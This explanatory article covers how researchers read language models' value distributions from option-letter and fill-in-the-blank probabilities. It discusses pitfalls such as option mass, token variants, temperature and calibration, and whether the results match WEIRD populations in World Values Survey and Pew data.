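# Reading Value Distributions from Language Models' Answer Probabilities, and Whether They Match WEIRD Populations

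## Language models, value surveys and WEIRD populations

A large language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Since about 2022, researchers have used these probabilities to study the opinions and values that such models express. They give a model a multiple-choice question from an opinion survey, look up the probability of each answer, and compare these probabilities with how people in different countries answered. Several of these studies have concluded that the models most resemble people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

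That conclusion depends on whether a model's values can be read from its answer probabilities and, if so, whose values they resemble. A study can get the first question wrong and still answer the second confidently, because the comparison can be calculated from any set of percentages, even meaningless ones.

### How a language model produces probabilities

Models work on tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens of thousands or more, and at every step it computes one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be positive or negative and have no natural unit, so a function named the softmax turns them into probabilities:

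$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one.

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "yes" with a logit of 2 and "no" with a logit of 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ is about 2.72, for a total of 10.11. The probability of "yes" is 7.39/10.11, or 73%, and the probability of "no" is 27%. Logits of 12 and 11 would give the same percentages, because only the difference between the logits matters. Each extra point of difference multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by about 2.72. In a real vocabulary, the probability is divided among all the tokens, and much of it may go to "Well", "I" or a line break instead of "yes" or "no".

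To write a reply, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A single run therefore gives a distribution over possible answers, which is why the method attracts researchers. A person who ticks "agree", by contrast, leaves no record of how close she came to ticking "disagree". But the model learned its probabilities from how often words follow one another in text, so researchers need a further argument to treat them as resembling the split of opinion in a population.

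The description so far applies to left-to-right models, the kind behind today's chatbots, which predict each token only from the text before it. Masked models, an older family whose best-known member is BERT, are trained to restore words hidden from a passage, using the text on both sides. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) tested three multilingual masked models by rewriting survey questions about values as sentences with a gap. A question about the importance of free time became "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", and the study compared the scores of "important" and "unimportant" as fillers. A masked model can handle a gap in the middle of a sentence just as well, because it also uses the words after the gap, which a left-to-right model cannot do when predicting the missing word.

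Developers first train a language model only to predict text, using a very large body of writing. This produces a base model. Given a survey question, a base model may continue with an answer or with another survey question, because questionnaires contain both. To make a chatbot, developers train the base model further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, which produces a post-trained model. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's replies and training makes replies like the ones they preferred more likely.

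Post-training therefore brings in a new set of people whose views may influence the model's answers. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied a post-trained model from the AI company Anthropic. Most of its original training text was English. The human feedback came mainly from North Americans, and another part of the training used a short list of written principles, some of them based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If such a model answers like an American, the cause could be the text, the raters or the principles, and we cannot tell which from the answer probabilities alone. Durmus and colleagues also note that models trained with RLHF tend to spread probability less evenly over the options than models trained without it.

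### The surveys on the human side

Researchers compare the model with a reference distribution: the share of surveyed people in a population who chose each option. Durmus and colleagues write it, for option $o$ of question $q$ in country $c$, as

$$P_c(o \mid q) = \frac{n_{o,c|q}}{n_{c|q}}$$

which is the number of people in the country who chose the option, divided by the number who answered the question. One of their questions offered a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy. The economy won 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians. The model assigned it 1.35%.

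Much of the human data comes from the World Values Survey (WVS), which an international network of researchers has run in waves since 1981. National teams interview representative samples face to face. The questionnaire has about 250 questions, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey*, on topics such as happiness, trust, religion, migration and corruption. The seventh wave shares a core of questions with a sister project, the European Values Study. The combined file covers more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries or regions, interviewed between 2017 and 2022, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. An eighth wave started in January 2024, with fieldwork planned to run into 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. A study that compares a 2026 model with wave 7 uses answers given four to nine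 years earlier.

The delay may do little harm for a question about the importance of God, but it can ruin the comparison for questions about current affairs. For example, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33% of Canadians had a favourable view of the United States, down from 57% in 2023.

Their figures come from the Global Attitudes surveys of Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. The spring 2026 round covered 42,151 people in 36 countries. Durmus and colleagues took 2,203 of their 2,556 questions from this series and the other 353 from the WVS, so a similarity score averaged over all the questions mostly reflects answers on Pew's topics, which include politics, media and technology.

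The usual Pew source for opinion within the United States is the American Trends Panel, which began in 2014. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* describes a panel of about 10,000 adults whom the Center selected at random; nobody can volunteer. In one wave, documented in Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), 87% of the sampled panelists responded, but the response rate falls to 3% when it counts everyone who declined to join or dropped out earlier. To correct for this, Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the country on age, education, race, religion, party, past vote and other traits. The margin of error in that wave was 1.4 percentage points for the whole sample and 4.2 for adults under 30, so a model whose answers differ from young Americans' by three points on one question may not actually differ from them.

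Geert Hofstede's survey is older and of another kind. Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, gathered answers from over 100,000 people between 1967 and 1973 while working at IBM, as *Hofstede's cultural attitudes research* recounts. He reduced the differences between countries to four dimensions, and later work brought the number to six:

- power distance, or how far people accept that power is unequal
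- individualism, as against loyalty to a group
- masculinity, his name for a preference for competition over care
- uncertainty avoidance
- long-term orientation
- indulgence, as against restraint

Hofstede gives each country one score per dimension. Arora and colleagues used a questionnaire with 24 questions, and a formula combines the answers to four of them into each score. They could not get the human answers to individual questions, so they could compare models with Hofstede's countries only on the scores. A score shows a country's average tendency but not how its people's answers vary. Critics have also objected that Hofstede treats each country as one culture and that his data are old.

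### The two axes of the cultural map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the WVS further, to a chart on which each country is a single point. *Exploring the Unknown* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005) describes its two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional societies stress religion, parental ties, deference to authority and national pride, and they reject divorce and abortion. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. At the survival end, people put economic and physical security first, report lower well-being, trust strangers less and tolerate out-groups less.

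Ten survey items determine a country's position on two value scales. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) list the items in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, and *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the answers that mark the survival end of one scale and the traditional end of the other.

| Item | Axis | Answer at the survival or traditional end |
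|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Survival / self-expression | Not very happy |
| Trust in people | Survival / self-expression | One should be careful |
| Signing a petition | Survival / self-expression | Would not sign |
| Homosexuality | Survival / self-expression | Never justifiable |
| Post-materialist index | Survival / self-expression | Security before self-expression |
| Importance of God | Traditional / secular-rational | Very important |
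| Autonomy index (qualities to teach a child) | Traditional / secular-rational | Obedience and faith before independence |
| Abortion | Traditional / secular-rational | Never justifiable |
| National pride | Traditional / secular-rational | Very proud |
| Respect for authority | Traditional / secular-rational | More of it would be good |

There is more than one way to get from ten answers to two coordinates. Nguyen and Ahmad took the 88 countries with complete data, put each country's mean answers on a common scale, and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the countries differ most and then the next most important direction independent of it. They stretched and shifted the two results to fit the published map:

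$$x = 1.81 \cdot PC_1 + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61 \cdot PC_2 - 0.01$$

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It standardises each respondent's answers, gives every component equal weight and averages them within the country, so that the same calculation applies to people and to models. Two studies that use different rules can therefore place the same model in different positions even when its answers are identical.

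A point on the map also doesn't show how much people within a country disagree. On the ten-point question about homosexuality, the mean is 5.5 both in a country where half the people choose 1 and half choose 10, and in a country where half choose 5 and half choose 6. Testing whether a model reproduces the spread of opinion requires comparing its answer probabilities with the reference distributions.

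The World Values Survey does not present its map neutrally. Its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the shift of richer populations towards secular and self-expressive values as an "emancipatory moral progression". Researchers can use the map's coordinates without accepting that judgement, which many people with traditional and survival values would reject.

### What WEIRD means

The acronym WEIRD comes from psychology. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) argued that behavioural scientists were making claims about all of humanity from a small and unusual part of it. They cited a count of research subjects in the leading journals of six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. Of these subjects, 96% came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population, and 68% were American. In the main journal of social psychology,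 two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

A narrow sample is a problem mainly when populations differ, so Henrich and colleagues reviewed the experiments that compared populations. They found large differences in areas that most researchers had assumed to be universal. Even susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, varied between societies. Across these experiments, WEIRD subjects were often at the extreme of the range.

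Their review deliberately left out personal values because researchers already expected these to differ between societies. It cited Inglehart's work as an example of a project that maps those differences. The paper that introduced the term WEIRD therefore does not say what WEIRD values are, and anyone who applies the label to a model's values has to take a description of them from the WVS, Pew or some other survey.

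Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agreed that the imbalance in samples was harmful, but suggested that people in different places may have played the economic games differently because they understood the situation differently, rather than because of deeper differences between them. The same concern applies to questionnaires, and more so when the respondent is a language model. Durmus and colleagues concede that these surveys were not designed for language models and have limited validity for this purpose.

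The WEIRD label is also a rough composite. Henrich and colleagues arranged their evidence into four contrasts: industrial against small-scale societies, Western against other industrial societies, Americans against other Westerners, and university-educated Americans against other Americans. They warned against treating these as steps along one continuum. A population can have some of the five traits in the acronym without the others. Japan, for example, is educated, industrialised, rich and democratic but not Western. The traits also apply at different levels, since education varies from person to person within a country while democracy is a property of the state. If a model's answers are closer to those of American graduates than to those of other Americans, that is evidence about its similarity to educated people, but hardly any evidence about its similarity to Westerners.

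WEIRD countries also differ in their positions on the cultural map. Inglehart and Welzel found that English-speaking societies, especially the United States, hold more traditional values than their wealth would predict, while historically Protestant Europe scores higher on both axes than its wealth and history would predict. A model could move from the American position towards the Swedish one, and a researcher could call it WEIRD both before and after. Durmus and colleagues used the term more broadly, for a result that included some South American countries alongside the United States, Canada and Australia.

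## Reading a distribution from the option letters

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Researchers have since changed many details of the procedure, but they still used its core in late 2026.

### From a survey question to percentages

One of the questions is how much people trust their spouse or partner to handle money responsibly. Pew offers four answers, "A great deal", "A fair amount", "Not much" and "Not at all", and records a refusal as a fifth. Santurkar and colleagues format this as a multiple-choice question, with the options labeled A to E. The text ends with "Answer:", so that a letter naturally comes next. They keep Pew's order because the answers form a scale from more trust to less. To get the model's default opinions, they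 don't tell it whom to imitate.

The software then runs the model over this text once, which is called a forward pass, without generating a reply. This gives a probability for every token that could follow "Answer:", and the researchers look up the probabilities of the option letters. Model providers return these as log probabilities, which are their natural logarithms. A log probability of 0 means 100%, and −0.45 means about 64%.

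The last step is to exponentiate the log probabilities, which turns them back into ordinary probabilities, and to divide each by their sum. With $\ell_i$ for the log probability of letter $i$, the share of that option is

$$D(i) = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B} + e^{\ell_C} + e^{\ell_D}}$$

These are the option-letter probabilities. They add up to one, like the reference distribution for a country, so researchers can compare the two.

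The formula leaves out option E, "Refused", because the other four answers have an order and a refusal has no place in it. Santurkar and colleagues calculate the refusal rate separately, as the probability of E divided by the total for A to E. This rate was 1.5% for Pew's respondents and between 13% and 21% for the four base models. The high figures need not mean that the models were reluctant to answer, because a model that spread its probability evenly over the five letters would give "Refused" 20%. The measure also doesn't cover refusals that a chatbot writes in its own words, which belong with the study of written answers.

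### A softmax over four letters

Although the procedure starts from probabilities over the whole vocabulary, the result depends only on the letters' logits. Write $Z$ for the sum of $e^{z_j}$ over every token in the vocabulary. The probability of letter $i$ is then $e^{z_i}/Z$, and rescaling gives

$$\frac{e^{z_i}/Z}{\sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} e^{z_j}/Z} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} e^{z_j}}$$

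The $Z$ cancels, leaving a softmax over four tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. This softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A log probability is the logit minus $\log Z$, which is the same for every token, so researchers who have only log probabilities can compute the same distribution.

Suppose a model gives the four answers about trust these (invented) logits:

| Option | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Share |
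|---|---|---|---|
| A. A great deal | 3.1 | 22.20 | 22% |
| B. A fair amount | 4.2 | 66.69 | 67% |
| C. Not much | 2.0 | 7.39 | 7% |
| D. Not at all | 1.1 | 3.00 | 3% |

The exponentials add up to 99.28, and each option's share is its exponential divided by that total. The shares in the table sum to 99% because of rounding.

### Option mass

Cancelling $Z$ simplifies the arithmetic but discards how much probability the letters held in total. If the exponentials of all the other tokens in the vocabulary add up to 5.2, the letters hold 95% of the next-token probability, with 21.2% on A, 63.8% on B, 7.1% on C and 2.9% on D. If the other tokens add up to 1,886, the letters hold only 5%, with 1.1% on A, 3.4% on B, 0.4% on C and 0.2% on D. Rescaling gives 22%, 67%, 7% and 3% in both cases.

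In the second case, the model would begin its reply with something other than an option letter 19 times out of 20. The published distribution would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart without knowing the option mass, which is the letters' total share of the probability before rescaling.

Santurkar and colleagues checked the option mass, which they called necessary to show that the distributions are more than noise. It was high for the models trained with human feedback and averaged at least 30% for every model, which they judged reasonable. That standard is generous, because with an option mass of 30%, the other 70% of the probability lies on tokens that the analysis ignores, including the letter for "Refused". The average also doesn't show how the option mass varies between questions. A model could average 30% by giving the letters 30% every time, or by answering three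 questions in ten with a letter and the rest in some other way. Distinguishing these cases requires the option mass for each question.

How much a low option mass matters depends on which other tokens received the rest of the probability. If most of it went to the start of "The answer is B", the model was answering in a different format, and the letters may still rank the options correctly. If most of it went to the start of "I don't have personal opinions", the letter shares describe a reply that the model would rarely give.

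There are two common remedies, and *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested both on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One is to start the model's reply with fixed words, such as "My answer is", and read the probabilities after them. This can move probability onto the options, but the researcher now chooses the first words of the reply. The other is to forbid every token that does not belong to a valid option. Forbidding a token is equivalent to setting its logit to minus infinity, so at the same temperature this produces exactly the restricted softmax above. The option mass is then always 100% and therefore uninformative, so a study that restricts the vocabulary still has to record the option mass from an unrestricted run.

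### Which tokens count as an answer

Many vocabularies contain both "A" and " A", with a leading space, as separate tokens with separate logits. Which one is more likely depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and on details such as whether the prompt ends in a space. Ahnert and colleagues add up the probabilities of all tokens that encode the same option. In a question about the 2016 American election, for example, "donald" and "Tru" both count towards Donald Trump.

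Leaving out a variant can reverse a result. Suppose " A" has 30%, "A" has 20%, " B" has 40% and "B" has 2%. A program that counts only the tokens with a leading space reports 43% for A and 57% for B. Adding each letter's variants before normalizing gives 54% for A and 46% for B. The program has to add probabilities rather than logits, because adding logits amounts to multiplying the probabilities.

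The opposite error is to count a token as an option letter when it is the start of other text. "A" is also an English word, so in the question about trust, a model about to write "A fair amount", which is option B, starts with the same token as a model choosing option A. Numbers or less common letters avoid this collision, though the model may favor some of them over others, as with any labels.

Numbered scales have a worse version of the problem. Many World Values Survey items use a scale from 1 to 10, and some tokenizers write 10 as "1" followed by "0". Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, faced this when they asked seven models to choose a number from 0 to 30 in two economic games. They rebuilt the two-digit answers by multiplying:

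$$P(23) = P(\text{first token is 2}) \times P(\text{next token is 3, given 2})$$

They credited a single digit with probability only if the next token was the one that marks the end of the reply.

The correction can matter a lot on a ten-point value question. If the first token is "1" with a probability of 30%, and the model then ends its reply 60% of the time and adds a "0" the other 40%, the answer 1 has a probability of 18% and the answer 10 has 12%. A program that reads only the first token gives all 30% to 1. On a question about how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), that program would count the 12% for the most permissive answer toward the most restrictive one.

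A single reply doesn't give all the probabilities to be multiplied, because those for the second digit depend on the first digit the model wrote. A full distribution therefore requires another query for each of the other possible first digits. With lettered options, the distribution can be read from a single token, which is a good practical reason to prefer them.

### Letters that the interface does not return

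Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token. Commercial models are usually available only through an interface that returns a short list of the most likely tokens. At the time of Santurkar and colleagues' study, OpenAI returned up to 100 tokens and AI21 Labs up to 10. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, used the top 20, and Montero-Porras and colleagues used the top five.

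If a letter is not on the list, its probability is unknown, but it has two upper limits. It cannot exceed the total probability of all the tokens that the interface left out. Nor can it exceed the smallest probability on the list, since otherwise the letter would have been on the list itself. Santurkar and colleagues take the smaller of the two:

$$p_{\text{missing letter}} \le \min\left(1 - \sum_{k \in \text{list}} p_k,\ \min_{k \in \text{list}} p_k\right)$$

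If the listed tokens add up to 97% and the least likely has 0.3%, the unlisted tokens share the remaining 3% and none can exceed 0.3%, so a missing letter can have at most 0.3%. This maximum is then used as the letter's probability, which overstates the probability of unpopular options. If two letters are missing, both get the same value, even if one is more likely.

The error is negligible when the option mass is high, because 0.3% out of 95% is a share of about 0.3%. The error grows as the option mass falls. In the example where the letters had a total probability of 5%, option D had a true probability of 0.15% and a true share of 3%. If D dropped off the list and was assigned 0.3% instead, its share would be almost 6%.

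Montero-Porras and colleagues add up the probability of the valid answers among the five returned tokens and call the sum coverage. When an analysis needs the complete distribution, they exclude any case with coverage below 0.90 rather than estimate the missing values. The rule is strict and easy to copy, but it creates a problem for the study of opinion. As they point out, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer passes easily, while one that spreads its probability over many answers may fail. With 31 possible numbers and only five returned tokens, a widely spread distribution cannot pass. The rule would therefore disproportionately exclude the cases in which the model's probabilities looked most like a divided public. Using four option letters and a list of 20 tokens largely removes this problem, and the threshold then mostly excludes cases in which the options together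 receive too little probability.

### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that makes a distribution sharper or flatter. The software divides every logit by a number $T$ before it applies the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For the four logits of the example the results are:

| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 89% | 1% | 0.2% |
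| 1 | 22% | 67% | 7% | 3% |
| 2 | 27% | 47% | 16% | 10% |

Changing the temperature never changes the options' ranking by probability, but it changes their shares a lot, and researchers compare those shares with a country's. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are, so it is the obvious default. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) chose it for that reason in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, but acknowledged that another value might bring a model's probabilities closer to the frequencies of human answers.

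Liu and colleagues asked models to answer as members of American groups, such as Democrats or women. They measured the distance between the models' answers and the real ones as the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. For Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1, the distance averaged 61% at a temperature of 0 and 47% at 2. The higher temperature reduced the distance by flattening distributions that had been much too sharp, not by adding information about the groups. Flattening brings a model closer to almost any population in which people disagree. Researchers who choose the temperature by its fit to human data should fit it on different questions from those they report.

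The temperature setting can also alter the reported probabilities without the researcher noticing. Liu and colleagues queried their commercial models at a temperature of 0 and got usable log probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned a one-hot distribution, with all the probability on a single letter, so they queried it at a temperature of 1 to recover the raw probabilities. Some interfaces probably report probabilities from before the temperature is applied and others from after. A researcher who used 0 throughout to get repeatable answers would have concluded that DeepSeek's model was completely certain about every question in the survey.

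### Which models still allow the measurement

Newer commercial models have made the method harder to use, mainly because they reason. A reasoning model writes out some working before it answers, so the first token after "Answer:" belongs to the working. Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning instead. That yields a distribution for one particular piece of reasoning, $r$, whereas the model's overall probability of answering A is an average over all the reasoning it might have produced:

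$$P(A) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(A \mid r)$$

If the model's reasoning ends with "so I would choose B", the probability of B is close to 100%, even if another attempt might have reached a different answer. Reading the probabilities after only one attempt can therefore make a model look far more certain than it is.

OpenAI does not return log probabilities when reasoning is on. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for log probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

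Even where OpenAI permits log probabilities, they haven't always worked. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that several models from GPT-5.2 onwards returned the log probability of the token they had written, but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives, which the letter method needs. The fault seems to have been temporary for at least some models, since one developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, and Montero-Porras and colleagues got five from it and its smaller versions.

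Google has removed log probabilities from its Gemini 3 models. A developer who asked about this was told on Google's forum that it was intentional (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). Anthropic's page on using OpenAI's software with Claude, which dates from the time of Claude Opus 4, lists the log-probability field as ignored.

| Model | Log probabilities of the options |
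|---|---|
| Open-weight models run by the researcher | Yes, for the whole vocabulary |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes, top 20 (Liu and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions | Yes, with reasoning off (Montero-Porras and colleagues) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off (OpenAI) |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No (OpenAI) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, by a user's report (J_Kvt) |
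| Gemini 3 models | No (J_Kvt) |
| Claude | Request ignored (Anthropic) |

So the letter method works on open-weight models and some older or smaller commercial ones, but not on several models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have sold as their best. Researchers can avoid OpenAI's restriction on some models by switching reasoning off, but this changes what they measure. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, reasons at medium effort by default, so its first-token probabilities without reasoning may differ from the answers its users receive.

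The substitute is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, as Nguyen and colleagues did for Claude 3, Gemini, Mistral-Large and GPT-5. Counting works with any model, including ones that reason, and the share of replies that contain a valid answer gives an estimate of the option mass. But counting is less precise than reading the probabilities directly. If the true share of an option is 67%, a count of 100 replies has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. An option with a true share of 1% will be missing from about a third of such samples.

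### One respondent or a population

Nguyen and colleagues set out two ways to interpret a well-measured answer probability, such as 90% for "yes", and apply both to the same models. They used 4,407 statements, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", that 2,046 Americans had rated. About 23 people rated each one. They asked each model whether it agreed with each statement, then rescaled the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to one.

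On the first reading, the model is one respondent who agrees with the statement, and the 90% is how firmly it agrees. On the second, the model is a population of simulated people, often called silicon samples, of whom 90% agree. Of the 21 people who rated this statement, 12 (57%) agreed. A model at 90% would get full marks as a respondent because its answer matches the majority's, but as a population it would be wrong by 33 percentage points.

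The respondent reading assumes that the model has a reasonably stable answer. If the preferred option changes when someone reorders the list, which happens often enough to need its own correction, the probabilities don't describe a single respondent. The reading also assumes that the leftover probability reflects doubt about the opinion, when it may reflect doubt about wording. Liu and colleagues hold a more modest version, treating the letter probabilities as a description of the model's behaviour, because software that always picks the most likely token will output the top letter. This needs no assumption about beliefs, but it supports claims only about how the model answers in that format.

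It is also odd to compare one respondent with a whole country, since we wouldn't expect a Swede's degree of certainty to match the split of opinion in Sweden. If we treat the model as one respondent, it is more natural to check whether its top answer agrees with the majority's, or where its top answers would place it on the cultural map.

Comparing the full distribution with a reference distribution, as Santurkar and colleagues do, requires something like the population reading, which makes stronger assumptions. The first is that each draw from the model counts as an independent person, so a probability of 70% means 700 people out of 1,000. The second is calibration, which means that the model's confidence in an answer corresponds to how often people give it. The argument for calibration is that the more often people endorse a statement in the training text, the more likely the model is to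 accept it. But people who write a lot of text are not a random sample of any country, and post-training changes the probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues concede that the assumption has no theoretical backing and rests on the empirical successes of earlier studies.

The researchers' own test of this method was discouraging. They scored each statement on how close the raters were to unanimity and how well they predicted the majority view. Scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. The best simulated populations, which came from older open-weight models such as Falcon-180B, had scores that correlated with the human scores at 0.41 to 0.43. Among OpenAI's models, the correlation fell from 0.33 for GPT-3.5 to 0.13 for GPT-4o. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, which the researchers attribute partly to post-training.

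Most of the 35 models in that test date from 2024 or earlier, but Liu and colleagues found the same sharpness in three open-weight models, including the more recent OLMo-3.1, on the World Values Survey. They measured entropy on a scale where 0 means that one option has the whole share and 1 means an even spread. People averaged 0.77, while the models' letter probabilities averaged between 0.17 and 0.51. At least for post-trained models, researchers have to show that the percentages are calibrated before reading them as shares of people.

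Even if a model were calibrated, letter probabilities collected one question at a time would not show which answers go together in the same person, as a survey file does. They cannot show, for example, whether the people who call God very important are also the ones who reject abortion. Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 in separate sessions whether it agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country" and whether most other people would agree. It gave a 95% probability to agreeing and a 40% probability to the claim that most others would agree, but these two figures don't determine how many of the simulated people who agreed also expected others to.

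## Fill-in-the-blank probes and how they differ

A cloze probe is a survey question rewritten as a sentence with a blank. In a multiple-choice question, the probability of "B" can reflect trust only if the model connects "B" with "A fair amount". Cloze probes avoid this step. Arora and colleagues were the first to use them to compare the values of different cultures.

### From a survey question to a score

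For each of Hofstede's 24 questions and 238 from the WVS, they chose two words from opposite ends of the answer scale. They left out two WVS categories, economic values and the post-materialist index, because those questions were hard to rewrite without losing information. The post-materialist index is one of the ten items behind the cultural map, so these probes cannot place a model on that map.

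| Probe | High word | Low word |
|---|---|---|
| Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___ | important | unimportant |
| I feel ___ to be a citizen of my country | proud | ashamed |
| Having the army rule is very ___ | good | bad |
| There is ___ corruption in my country | abundant | no |

Rewriting can change the question. Someone who isn't proud of her country need not be ashamed of it.

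The score is the difference between the two log probabilities:

$$s = \log P(\text{important}) - \log P(\text{unimportant})$$

Suppose a model gives "important" a log probability of −1.2 and "unimportant" one of −4.0, which are 30.1% and 1.8%. The score is 2.8, so "important" is about 16 times as likely. A softmax over just these two words turns the score into a share:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.8}} = 0.94$$

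This is the same restricted softmax, applied to words instead of letters, and it also hides how much probability falls outside the options. The two words together hold only 32% of the probability, and the score ignores the other 68%, which is spread over other words.

### Thirteen languages, three models

Arora and colleagues tested mBERT and XLM, both trained on Wikipedia, and XLM-R, trained on 2.5 terabytes of web text. They ran the probes in 13 languages and used each language to represent one country: Romania, Greece, Pakistan, Iran, the Philippines, Indonesia, Germany, Malaysia, Bangladesh, Serbia, Turkey, Vietnam and South Korea. They wanted languages spoken mainly in one country or a small region, which ruled out English and Spanish.

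On the WVS probes, the answers differed significantly for 42% of the 78 pairs of countries in XLM-R, 46% in XLM and 51% in mBERT. On Hofstede's dimensions, they differed for 10% in XLM-R, 6% in XLM and none in mBERT, which the researchers attribute to having only six scores per country to test. They read the WVS result as a sign that the models preserve differences between cultures, but German and Urdu scores can differ for reasons unrelated to what Germans and Pakistanis value. For example, one language may use its word for "unimportant" more often.

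If the probes measured something real in the training text, models trained on similar text should rank the countries similarly. Arora and colleagues checked this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On security, mBERT and XLM-R agreed well (0.83). On religious values, the correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.09 (between the two models trained on Wikipedia), 0.05 and −0.31. Across eleven WVS categories and three pairs of models, 13 of the 33 correlations were significant.

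Agreement with the surveys was worse. None of the 33 correlations between a model's ranking and the survey's was significant, and they ranged from −0.38 to 0.50. With 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to count as significant, so the test could easily have missed a modest relationship. Scoring only one of the two words made 3 of 66 WVS correlations significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% level.

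The proposed explanations concern the training text. Wikipedia's editors are not typical of their countries, and people may express themselves differently online than in a survey. Both explanations are plausible, but the score itself may also be flawed.

### Words the model expects anyway

A language model gives common words more probability than rare ones in almost any sentence. In the corruption probe, it therefore tends to give "no" more probability than the much rarer "abundant", however corrupt the country is.

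Kurita, Vyas and colleagues had already dealt with this problem in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), which tested BERT for gender stereotypes. To see whether BERT associates programmers with men, they took the probability of "he" in "___ is a programmer". Then they blanked out the profession too and took the probability of "he" in "___ is a ___". Dividing the first probability by the second shows how much the word "programmer" raises or lowers the chance of "he". With this correction, they found significant effects for all five associations they tested, whereas an older method based on distances between word representations had found none in BERT.

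For a value probe, the same correction means subtracting the score of a neutral sentence:

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = s_{\text{probe}} - s_{\text{neutral}}$$

If a neutral sentence such as "This is ___" already scores 2.1, three quarters of the original score for free time came from the choice of words. Correcting for this lowers the score to 0.7 and the share from 94% to 67%.

Arora and colleagues did not make this correction. They compared only the ranking of countries, but rankings need it too, because each language has its own pair of words. Suppose the German probe scores 2.8 against a neutral 2.1, and the Turkish probe scores 2.0 against a neutral 0.5. Germany ranks higher on the raw scores, but Turkey ranks higher after the correction, with 1.5 to Germany's 0.7.

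How well the correction works depends on the neutral sentence, and there is no obviously right one. People tend to write about things that matter to them, so part of the 2.1 could reflect what they care about and not just how common the words are. The corrected 67% describes how far the mention of free time shifts the odds, rather than how often the model would choose "important" over "unimportant".

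### The same probes in a newer model

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, tested 237 of the WVS probes on mT5, a multilingual model that fills gaps by generating text. They used the same 13 languages and three model sizes, from 0.3 to 1.2 billion parameters. They used a two-way softmax to compute a share for each question, and these shares formed a profile for each language. To make the human data comparable, they merged each middle answer with the nearer extreme, so that "important" counted together with "very important". The profiles again correlated poorly with the surveys.

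Any two sizes of mT5 picked the same word on about 80% of the questions, but word frequency alone could produce that much consistency. If two models each picked the more common word on 90% of the questions, independently of each other, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of them.

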